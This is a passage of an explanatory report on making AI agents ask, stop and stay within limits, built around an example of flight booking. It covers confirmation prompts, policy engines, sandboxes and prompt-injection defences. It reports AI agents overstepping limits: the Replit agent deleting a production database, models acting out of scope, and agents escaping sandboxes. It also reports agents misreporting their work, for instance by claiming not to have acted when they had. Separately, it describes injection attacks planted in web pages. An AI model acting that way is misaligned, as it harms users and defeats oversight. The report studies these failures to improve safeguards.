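The extra self-assessment may also distract the agent. Across Matsnev's five benchmarks, average task success was 28.6% with a single confidence rating and 27.0% with his method, and in some failed runs the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete. GPT-5.1 was overconfident about its actions on every benchmark. Confidence ratings like these can help trigger a question, but they are too unreliable to use as p(s) in the formula.

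### Asking the user, checking the world, or stopping

When an agent is unsure, asking the user is often the wrong response. An agent booking a flight for Maya should ask her which weekend she wants, but it should check the airline's site to find out whether a fare can be changed. If the cheapest remaining ticket costs $640 and Maya's limit is $600, neither source can make the purchase acceptable under that limit, so the agent should stop.

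In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps from τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark. The information at issue was a fact about the world in 89.1% of the steps and something only the user could supply in 10.9%, so an agent that asked the user whenever it was unsure would usually be asking the wrong source.

Their method separates the two kinds of doubt by having a model guess several versions of what the user wants. For each version k, it estimates pₖ, the probabilities of the possible next actions. If p̄ is the average of these estimates over K versions, then

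H(p̄) = [H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)] + (1/K) Σ H(pₖ)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The part in square brackets measures how far the versions disagree about what to do. The last part is the doubt that would remain even if the agent knew what the user wanted. Suppose the agent knows exactly which flight to book for each weekend, but not which weekend Maya means. All of its uncertainty is then in the brackets, and it should ask her. If it knows the weekend but can't tell which of two fares includes a bag, the uncertainty is all in the last part, and it should read the fare rules. When both parts are high, the agent asks the user first, because what it needs to look up may depend on her answer.

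With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as the agent, the method raised average success on the retail and airline tasks from 17.4% to 28.2%. It also cut the number of steps from 28.9 to 21.3, so the extra questions and checks saved more steps than they took. The best earlier method reached 23.6% success. A version that could only ask the user reached 25.2%, and one that could only check facts reached 22.9%. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, improved from 37.1% to 48.2% but still failed more than half the tasks.

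Once an agent has decided to ask, it needs a good question. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to write questions for other agents, with this reward:

reward = (1/L) × [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

G is the text of the user's true goal, which is L tokens (word fragments) long, x is the conversation so far, and Q and A are the question and the answer. The reward is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model assigns to the true goal, and 0 if the model asks nothing. During training, a simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have earned a high reward by always asking whether there was anything else it should know.

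Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task and lowered average success slightly, to 23.0%. When Deng and colleagues instead rewarded questions that another LLM judged good, success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, compared with 14.3% with no questions. Allowing more questions raised success up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell.

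Asking questions also has limited benefit. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, average success reached 17.8% with the trained questioner and 18.0% when the agent was given the user's complete goal at the start. Most of the remaining failures therefore had little to do with missing instructions.

Information gain also differs from the value of an answer because it leaves out the stakes. The agent's 80–20 uncertainty about Maya's weekend has an entropy of 0.72 bits whether the wrong ticket costs $300 or $10. A reward based on information alone would be the same in both cases, though the answer is worth $60 in the first and $2 in the second. In both of these experiments, a language model played the user and answered without delay or impatience, so the results don't show how many questions a person would put up with.

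### Knowing when not to act

For some tasks, the agent should do nothing irreversible and explain why. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in each pair differ in one detail. The agent should complete the first but not the second, because a parameter is missing, the instructions contradict each other, a tool is broken or the evidence conflicts. It passes the second if it withholds the action and either refuses or asks for clarification. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

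Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. On average, models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back on 59.1% of those they should not have. They did worst when evidence conflicted, getting an average of 28% of pairs correct, and best when tools were missing, with an average of 67%.

When asked in the travel tasks to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. That would leave a real traveller with no flight. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it carried out the action and then told the user that it had not. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

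In 74% of the failures that arose partway through a task, the agent went ahead even though the result of a tool call already contained the warning, so more checking would not have prevented them. The models also did not hold back more when an action would change something. Their success rate at holding back was 58.5% on tasks that altered records or sent messages and 61.8% on tasks that only produced a report. Under the rule for asking, they should have been much more careful on tasks that altered records or sent messages.

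Newer models don't reliably show more restraint. Restraint improved by 13 percentage points across generations of Claude and by 22 across generations of Gemini, but it declined in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families as they became better at completing tasks. Only Claude Opus 4.7 scored higher on restraint (79.0%) than on completion (76.5%). Software generated all the tasks, though three human reviewers judged at least 94% of a sample to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and this autumn's leading models might score differently.

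### When in the task to ask

A good question can still come too late. Gulati and colleagues removed information from 84 tasks, then supplied it after the agent had used 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions it would normally need. Across more than 6,000 runs with four models, the effect depended on what was missing. The clearest results come from a benchmark of short tasks that use many tools, where the researchers counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

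| Missing information arrives | What the user wants | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of the actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent should ask about an unclear goal before it starts, because if it misunderstands the goal, nearly everything it does afterwards is wasted. It can ask for missing data later, since it can do other parts of the task first and sometimes finds the data by itself. For example, Maya's agent should ask about the weekend before it searches for fares, but can leave her frequent-flyer number until it reaches the passenger form.

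These figures are based on 18 and 28 combinations of task and model, and the pattern is weaker elsewhere. On office tasks, the timing of goal information made no reliable difference, partly because the agents failed most tasks even with complete instructions. Gulati and colleagues also say in their abstract that agents do worse with information supplied after the midpoint than with none, but their software repair results contradict this. Agents that learned the goal after 90% of the actions solved 71% of the tasks, against 46% for agents that never learned it. Late information can help when the work is easy to revise, as code is, but not after an agent has paid for a nonrefundable ticket.

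When models decided for themselves when to ask, they rarely asked early. In 300 further sessions on incomplete office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed more tasks than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) with far fewer questions, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude that its questions were better.

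### Why people stop reading confirmation prompts

A question helps only if the agent detects its own uncertainty, whereas a confirmation prompt also covers mistakes made with high confidence. Before the payment, the program pauses, shows Maya the airline, the dates and the total, and waits for her approval. By the same arithmetic as before, this is worthwhile even with a very good agent. If 2% of its bookings are wrong and each wrong one costs $300, a check that catches them all saves an average of $6 per booking, slightly more than the $5 of attention it takes.

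The calculation changes if the agent asks for approval at every step, because most steps, such as opening a page or sorting results, are harmless. If careful reading would prevent a $300 mistake at one prompt in a thousand, it would save Maya 30 cents per prompt on average. She will reasonably start to approve prompts unread, including the one for the payment. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, cite research on alarm fatigue going back to the 1990s to support this worry, but they didn't test it on users.

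Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it, because most of the proposed actions may have been fine. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, found that new users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in. This works for code because a programmer can usually restore it, but a shopper who interrupts after the agent has paid is too late to stop the payment.

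Sometimes an agent fails to show a prompt when it should, so even a careful user has no chance to review the action. In February 2025, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's browser agent Operator to find cheap eggs for delivery. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him, although OpenAI had said that Operator would seek approval before placing an order.

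Chen and colleagues try to reduce the number of prompts without losing the important ones. Their guard is a small separate model that reviews each proposed action and chooses between executing it, asking the user and refusing. If refusal is the most probable choice, the guard refuses. Otherwise it compares the probabilities of the other two:

execute if p(execute) ÷ [p(execute) + p(ask)] ≥ τ, otherwise ask

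The threshold τ has the same role as 1 − c/L in Maya's case, although the guard's probabilities don't directly estimate whether she would be satisfied. An operator can raise τ where mistakes would do more harm. The best balance between asking needlessly and failing to ask when it should came at τ = 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a support-ticket system.

In a test of 1,436 actions, the guard asked about 5.1% of those it should have executed without asking, and executed 5.0% of those it should have asked about. For Claude Opus 4.7, working from instructions alone, the rates were 13.5% and 14.8%. The comparison favours the guard because Chen and colleagues trained it on similar examples labelled in the same way. On an email service they left out of the training, its lead in overall accuracy shrank to 85.4% against 80.8%. There it asked unnecessarily more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (16.5%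 against 11.5%) but failed to ask when it should have less often (7.7% against 20.5%). Reviewing each action took about 1.6 seconds.

### What works now

The most dependable approach is to base confirmation on an action's consequences. Maya's agent can search, compare and fill in forms freely, but must ask before it pays, cancels or sends personal data. The provider can set this short list in advance and also require a fingerprint or face scan for payments. The list is safer if ordinary software enforces it, because a model left to recognise these moments itself can miss them, as the Operator purchase shows. Providers can also reduce the need to ask by making mistakes easier to undo. An agent has less reason to interrupt if it reserves a fare for 24 hours or buys from a shop with free returns.

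Approving a plan in advance replaces many small prompts with one worth reading. The agent might propose flights out on Thursday and back on Sunday, with at most one stop, for no more than $600, and then ask Maya again only if it has to depart from this plan. She sees the plan early, when correcting the goal helps most. But the agent still has to notice when the plan no longer fits. In 97 of Liu and colleagues' 263 pairs, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work.

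Remembered preferences save Maya from answering the same question twice. They can also change the right decision about the same action, since one user wants to approve every calendar entry and another has told the agent not to ask. Chen and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases in which a stored note about the user reversed the correct choice. Claude Opus 4.7 chose correctly in 72.5% of cases without the note and 56.5% with it. The guard, which had been trained on such notes, scored 88.4% without the note and 87.0% with it. Preferences also go out of date. Maya may have been happy with five o'clock departures until she had a child, so when the agent asks her to approve the ticket, it should show her which remembered preferences it has used.

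No agent in these experiments had to estimate how much a mistake would harm its user, and that estimate is the hardest part of the rule to get. A provider can look up the price of a ticket but not how much the trip matters to the user. If Maya is giving the opening talk, arriving a day late would be far worse for her than losing $300, and the agent may not know that it has anything to ask about.

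## Limits enforced outside the language model

Maya's $600 limit should protect her even when the agent doesn't realise it should ask her something. It may fail to do so if it is only stated in the prompt, where it is part of the text from which the model predicts a continuation. There, the limit makes a $640 purchase less likely, but the program will still carry one out if the model requests it. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, and recommends such wording for guiding a model but not for enforcing a policy.

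In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software. He reported that he had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted his production database, which held real records. His instruction was in the agent's prompt, but the agent also had working access to the database, and no other software blocked the command.

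Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used the airline part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, to measure how often a small open model, Gemma-4-26B, breaks rules in its prompt. Of the 353 actions that changed a record, 234 (66.3%) broke one of the airline's rules, most often because the agent had not obtained the customer's confirmation. The share falls to 36.8% if a single "yes" counts as confirmation for several announced changes.

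Leading models obey far more often, but they don't improve steadily. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model exceeds its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). The model also gave less accurate accounts of what it had done.

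According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and Jain said it is hard to balance the two. An agent that keeps trying when the airline's form rejects Maya's passport number is useful, but the same persistence may lead it to exceed her spending limit.

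GPT-6 Astra's score of zero came from one test, and the model did worse in others. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation.

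OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI is investigating the cause (Infobae, *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad*, 2026). Maya therefore can't rely on the agent's own report to know whether it kept to her limits.

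### How a policy engine works

The program around the model carries out the model's requests, so it can check each one first. The software that does this is a policy engine, which is separate from the model and compares each proposed action with written rules. A payment goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a request to pay an airline a certain amount for a certain booking.
2. The program sends the request to the policy engine before doing anything else with it.
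3. The engine looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as how much the agent has already spent.
4. The engine compares the request with the rules and returns one of three results: run, block or hold for approval.
5. If the engine blocks the payment, the model receives an error that names the rule, and it can look for another flight. If the engine holds the payment, the program waits for Maya.

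Her rule might look like this:

```
when the agent proposes pay(airline, booking, total):
    spent = sum of payments already made for this trip

    if booking is not a return flight to the conference:   BLOCK
    if spent + total > $600:                               BLOCK
    if Maya has not approved this booking at this total:   HOLD
    otherwise:                                             RUN
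```

Suppose the agent first proposes a $640 flight. The engine blocks the payment because it would bring total spending to $640, over the $600 limit. The agent then proposes a $430 flight. This passes both blocking checks, but Maya hasn't approved it yet, so the engine holds the payment and shows her the details. Once she approves, the payment goes through. If the agent later tries to add a $180 upgrade, the engine blocks it because the total would reach $610. A rule that limited each payment separately would have allowed the upgrade.

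The comparison is reliable only if the facts it uses are correct. If the model enters the total, it may include a $585 fare but omit a $25 baggage fee, so the engine should read the total from the airline's payment form. Yu and colleagues' engine accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. A statement by the model that Maya has approved a payment therefore has no effect. Each approval works only once, so the agent needs a new one to retry a failed payment.

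The engine also has to cover every route to the action. If Maya's card details are saved in a browser that the agent controls, the agent can pay without calling the payment tool. In one test for *Sapien*, a Google study, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) closed a similar gap by switching off a tool that ran arbitrary Python code, because an agent with that tool could do almost anything under a single permission. It also matters who can edit the rules. If the bakery employee who set up the agent can raise her own $2,000 limit, the limit gives no protection.

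### Wright's prototype

Wright applied this division between model and rules to agents that represent different people. His demonstration, in which Jun's agent arranges a meeting with Nigel's, includes a component for each of his six requirements. It identifies people by WebIDs, web addresses that each stand for one person. Jun's agent follows Nigel's WebID to his profile and uses that to find his agent. Access policies set the conditions for using data, and a digital signature shows that the calendar came from Jun. The calendar is in RDF, a notation that breaks information into short statements a program can parse. Only the task itself, which is vague, is sent in plain English.

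The rules are in Notation3, a language for facts and if–then rules that ordinary software can apply. The work divides as follows:

| Step | What the language model does | What the Notation3 rules do |
|---|---|---|
| Jun asks for a meeting with Nigel next week | Works out who Nigel is and selects the data that the task needs | |
| Permission | | Find the policies on that data; if they don't let Nigel read it, the agent asks Jun |
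| Request | Writes a message about the task, which goes out with the signed calendar | |
| Belief | | Accept the calendar as fact, because Nigel trusts Jun as a source |
| Proposal | Suggests a time | Check for clashes and for Nigel's confirmation |
| Acceptance | | Check that Jun's agent can believe the reply and that she is free, then record the meeting |

If the model suggests an hour when Jun is teaching, the rules block it, whatever reasons the model gives. Wright mentions that an agent could enforce a daily spending limit the same way, since a formal record includes the price as a number.

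Some of the model's choices go unchecked, however. If it picks the wrong Nigel from Jun's contacts, and that Nigel already has permission to read her calendar, every rule is still satisfied. The rules check that Nigel is allowed to see the selected data, but not that the meeting requires it. Nigel's agent also accepts Jun's claims on every subject. Wright planned to limit trust by subject, so that an agent might trust a certified airline about flight times and prices but not about medical data. Terms of use were also unfinished, because the policy language in the recorded demonstration did not require Nigel's agent to agree to any.

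Wright published a video and the code, but no user study or error rate. The demonstration shows that the parts work together for one simple errand between two cooperative agents. It does not show how often the model would choose the wrong person or data, or whether people would read the permission requests before granting them.

### Turning plain language into rules

Few users will write rules in a formal language such as Notation3, so *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model translate the user's words into formal rules, which the user then checks. In the paper's example, the user writes that the agent may read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but may not open the financial folders. The model looks up which folders exist and drafts a policy that permits access to the projectAlpha folders and denies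 access to "financials2023". Once the user has corrected and approved the draft, ordinary software enforces it.

South and colleagues recommend that the enforced rules govern resources, such as files, accounts and tools, because software can list these exactly. A description of a task, such as "draft a financial report", is harder to pin down, so they would leave it mainly as guidance for the model. Many people have already set a resource permission without an agent, when they let an app read their calendar. (South and colleagues would also record an agent's limits in a delegation credential, a signed record that shows a service what the user has authorised.)

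They left the accuracy of the translation to later work, and Yu and colleagues have measured part of it. Their system, NOMOS, has a language model read a company's written policy five times and draft rules from each clause. Software then repairs or rejects rules that can't work, merges duplicates, and drops any that too few of the five readings produced. From the airline's policy, the model drafted 79 rules, of which 29 (37%) had structural defects, and the software reduced the 79 to ten. From a retailer's policy, the model drafted 53 rules, of which seven (13%) had structural defects.

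Some of the defects would have stopped all work. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity, including the two tools that check identity. Another draft would have required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. In a development test with a telephone company's policy, a clause required staff to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by replaying old conversations through the rules, which blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well.

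Missing rules attract less attention because they never block anything. NOMOS produced no rule for two of the retailer's clauses, one about which card may receive a refund and one against exchanging an item for itself. Violations of these two clauses made up 21 of the 40 that remained once the rules were in force. Maya would make the same kind of mistake if she capped the fare but forgot about the fees.

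Vague words, such as South and colleagues' examples "sensitive data" and "private emails", cause a different problem. If Maya says "not too early", translating that into a limit means choosing an hour, and she may never have thought of one. Yu and colleagues report violation rates of 66.3% and 36.8%, which differ only in what counts as a confirmation.

Other conditions are clear, but the software can't check them. The airline's policy requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer says yes, and Yu and colleagues left this part out of their automatic check because software can't reliably verify it. A leading model, given the same policy, wrote a rule that required authentication, although the airline had no tool for it. The rule would have blocked all 14 tools, but a check at loading removed it. Suppose Maya wants the ticket only if her co-speaker is also going. Unless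 a tool can find that out, the best rule is to hold the payment and ask her.

Users are supposed to catch such errors when they review the policy, but South and colleagues warn that people may overlook subtle ones and that long policies are especially hard to check. Sample verdicts might be easier to review than the rules. If the program showed Maya that it would permit a $585 fare with a $25 bag, she could tell at a glance that something was wrong.

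### What the systems achieve, and what they cost

Newer systems are usually compared with AgentSpec and Progent. AgentSpec gives developers a language for writing rules that software enforces while the agent runs. Yu and colleagues cite its results for rules that a language model wrote for robots and similar agents. These rules had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so they raised few false alarms but missed nearly three in ten of the cases they should have caught. Progent restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. A language model writes these permissions for each task and updates them as the agent works.

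Sapien, Google's prototype, also writes a policy for each task, but its rules can depend on what the agent has done and seen. If a user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to read the transactions before it sends anything. The agent can then send money only to someone who appears in last week's records, and only the amount shown there. The engine tracks the agent's progress through the permitted sequence and blocks any call that doesn't continue it. For Maya, a similar policy would let the agent pay only for a fare that its own search returned.

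The model that writes a Sapien policy normally sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so a hostile web page can't influence it. If the user asks the agent to work through a to-do list, the engine leaves a gap in the policy and fills it after the agent has fetched the list.

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, which plants text meant to divert an agent from its task. The table gives the main results.

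| System | What it enforces | Measured effect | Effect on task completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, rerun by Yu and colleagues | Tools and arguments, set for each task | Successful attacks in banking fell from 46.5% to 5.6% | Fell from 79.2% to 62.5% |
| NOMOS, banking | Rules from a written policy | Successful attacks fell from 46.5% to 0% | Fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |
| NOMOS, airline | Rules from a written policy | Violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of changes | Rose from 39.2% to 47.6% |
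| Sapien, AgentDojo | Order of calls, and arguments that depend on earlier results | Policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 tasks |
| Sapien, longer office tasks | The same | Policies ruled out 62–85% of attacks | Within 4% of an unrestricted agent in the full test |

The rows are not directly comparable because Yu and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded against a working agent, while Tiffany and colleagues applied a harsher standard. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would do the damage. By that standard, a simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87% of attacks in AgentDojo but only 32% in the full test on longer tasks, where the attacks misused tools that the task required.

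Both teams tested their own systems. Yu and colleagues compared NOMOS with a competitor, Progent, using a small model and only 16 banking tasks, and the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. They wrote the banking policy themselves and revised it after one clause had reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Progent's developers report a much better result for their system, with the attack success rate falling from 39.9% to 1.0% and task completion falling by three percentage points.

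Rules can improve the agent's work where breaking a rule spoils the result. On the airline tasks, blocking an improper cancellation gave the agent a chance to find the correct solution, and the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts rose from 20% to 32%. That increase and the one in the table are both within the range of chance, but the gains for two, three and four attempts are not. The agent also changed fewer records (116, compared with 353 without the rules). *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found a similar benefit from four short, hand-written checks. Yu and colleagues report that the checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older small model, on the airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%. On the retail tasks, NOMOS made no significant difference to success (52.4% without it, 50.2% with it).

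Enforced limits interfere most with legitimate tasks when the agent has to act on something it found by reading. NOMOS's banking rules permit payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. When a user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill, the rules blocked the correct payment as well as the attacker's. In a simulated office chat, correcting the rules stopped the remaining attacks, which had succeeded in 15 of 105 cases, but cut completed tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Maya's errand has the same problem, because she hasn't named an airline and the agent has to find one. A rule that allowed payments only to companies she had named would stop the agent from booking anything, so payments to an unfamiliar airline should require her approval.

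Sapien also failed tasks because of minor mismatches between its policies and the stored data. One policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed "London Luxury". Another blocked a change to a rent payment because the user had called it a standing order and the bank had stored it as a single payment.

### Staging, sandboxes and undo

An agent can follow every rule and still make a mistake, so it helps if its mistakes are easy to reverse. Staged execution separates preparing an action from making it final. The agent drafts the email, fills the basket or edits a copy of the records, and nothing takes effect until a person or a program approves it. Maya's agent could reserve a fare first and pay later. In Liu and colleagues' travel tasks, some models cancelled a flight before finding that they couldn't rebook it. Staging would have helped there too, because an engine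 could block the cancellation until the agent holds a replacement.

A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a test copy of a database, where an agent can make mistakes without affecting real systems or data. After Replit's agent deleted Lemkin's data, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. With that separation, the agent's command would have destroyed only test data.

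Agents can escape their sandboxes. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that another agent later got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Maya's agent can't be cut off in the same way because it needs the internet to book a flight.

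Backups let people restore data after a mistake. Lemkin's agent told him that the deletion was irreversible, but he was able to restore the database himself. An agent's output about what can be undone is therefore a poor basis for deciding what to permit. The agent must also be unable to change or delete the backup, or a single mistake can destroy both the data and its backup.

Much of what an agent does online changes other people's records as well as the user's. Restoring Maya's mailbox does not remove a sent email from the recipient's mailbox, and a company that has received her passport number can keep it. She can delete a public post but not the copies others have made. If she cancels a nonrefundable ticket, she gives up the seat without getting her money back, and she can get out of a contract only with the other party's consent or a legal right to withdraw. Even when a purchase is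 refundable, the refund is a second transaction that depends on the merchant.

Actions like these are among the few that should always require the user's confirmation. Tiffany and colleagues would place that confirmation after Sapien's check, because a request alone doesn't show how much risk the user accepts.

### Whether fixed rules can replace judgement

One objection to these limits is that Maya wants a good flight, and no rule describes one. Her rule accepts a $430 flight at five in the morning and blocks a direct one at $605 that she might gladly take. *Law-Following AI* (2025) raises a similar objection in law. Earlier scholars proposed coding a few legal rules into machines because they assumed that computers couldn't interpret ordinary legal language. The article argues that current models can do so with some reliability, so developers should design agents to obey the law in general.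 Such an agent might ask Maya about the $605 flight, as a good assistant would.

Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 159 of the agents' actions against the same clauses that their hand-written checking program covers, and the two disagreed on 77. In 30 of these cases, the records showed that the model had a fact wrong. For example, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier were past a 24-hour cancellation deadline. The program was wrong in three cases. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, such as whether one "yes" covers several changes, and one remained unresolved. Software should clearly do the arithmetic, but *ToolGuardian* (2026) notes that "determinism is not the same as correctness," and a program's interpretation of a clause is not automatically the right one.

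Using a language model to check changes is also slower. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, which has a language model review every change, and found that conversations took 74% longer on average with it. Their own engine decides in microseconds.

Sapien combines the two methods. When code can't check a condition, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, the engine gives a language model a narrow yes-or-no question and only those two texts. The answer can block an action that the fixed rules permit, but it can't override a block by those rules. If the model wrongly answers yes, the email may be a poor summary, but it still goes only to the person the user named.

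Maya's rule could also hold fares between $600 and $650 for her approval and block only those above $650. She would then review only the few flights that need her judgement.

Fixed rules are therefore good at setting outer bounds, and the objection holds only if someone expects them to ensure good choices within those bounds. A lot can still go wrong within them. The bakery's agent could spend $2,000 every month on flour that nobody needs. Maya's engine would also allow the $590 flight that earns her provider a commission if she approved it without knowing about the $430 one.

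## Instructions hidden in web pages and messages

A spending limit caps what the agent can pay, but prompt injection can still influence what it buys below the limit. Suppose someone posts a message to AI agents on an airline review page, claiming that this traveller wants the premium fare. If the model takes the message as Maya's wish, the agent proposes a $595 ticket instead of the $430 one, and the price passes the policy engine's check. An attacker could also post a request for her calendar. Neither attack requires access to Maya's computer, account or agent.

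This happens because the model receives everything as one stream of text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the program marks each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool before joining them. These marks are also just text. The model has learned from examples to give Maya's words more weight than a web page's, but nothing in the program forces it to.

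The model also cannot ignore every instruction it reads. The airline tells travellers on its form to enter their names as they appear in their passports, and Maya wants her agent to do so. That instruction may look like the line in the review, but the two differ in who wrote them and in whether following them helps with her errand.

Developers can train the model to resist hidden instructions, filter its inputs and outputs, or design the program so that a model that follows them can do little harm. Training and filtering make a successful attack less likely, but only the program's design can rule out some of its consequences.

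### Training and filtering

Developers train a model to resist prompt injection by attacking it with automated tools, collecting the attacks that work and retraining the model on them. A larger collection doesn't always give better protection. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers from Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two attack tools on the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection, then tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other version in 11. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the larger collection gave weaker protection in three of four such comparisons. The researchers think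 that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so the model trains on thousands of variations of a few attacks.

Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard injections succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the team had picked because they were vulnerable to attack.

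A filter is separate software, often another model, that checks incoming text for injected instructions or checks the agent's proposed actions for dangerous ones. Filters can block the user's task along with the attack. PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the data the agent needed from it. Help Net Security reports that under one attack, PromptGuard stopped slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. If a filter discards the airline's whole fare page because of one suspicious line, it blocks the attack but also keeps the agent from booking Maya's flight.

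Companies usually combine several of these measures. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft strengthens the developer's instructions, separates untrusted text from the rest of the input and runs a filter called Prompt Shields.

### How often attacks succeed

Nasr and colleagues showed in 2025 that several defences failed against attackers who adapted to them, so a success rate means little unless we know who attacked and how many attempts they had. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, gives these details. The table shows the results for the model with extended reasoning.

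| Setting | Attacker | Attempts | Without extra safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, computer use and other tools | 1,130 attacks from a contest, chosen because they worked on several models | 1 or 15 | 0.2% chance of success within 1 attempt, 2.0% within 15 | Not tested |
| Coding | Automated attacker, tuned on earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
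| Computer use | Automated attacker, tuned on the test itself | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browser | Professional testers | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | None, 0 of 129 scenarios |

In coding, only about one attempt in 180 worked, but with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios.

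The browser result is the most relevant to Maya, and much of it is due to the safeguards, which filtered both incoming text and outgoing actions. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model on many tests, succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. By the same reasoning as for the 300 flawless bookings, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3% of such scenarios.

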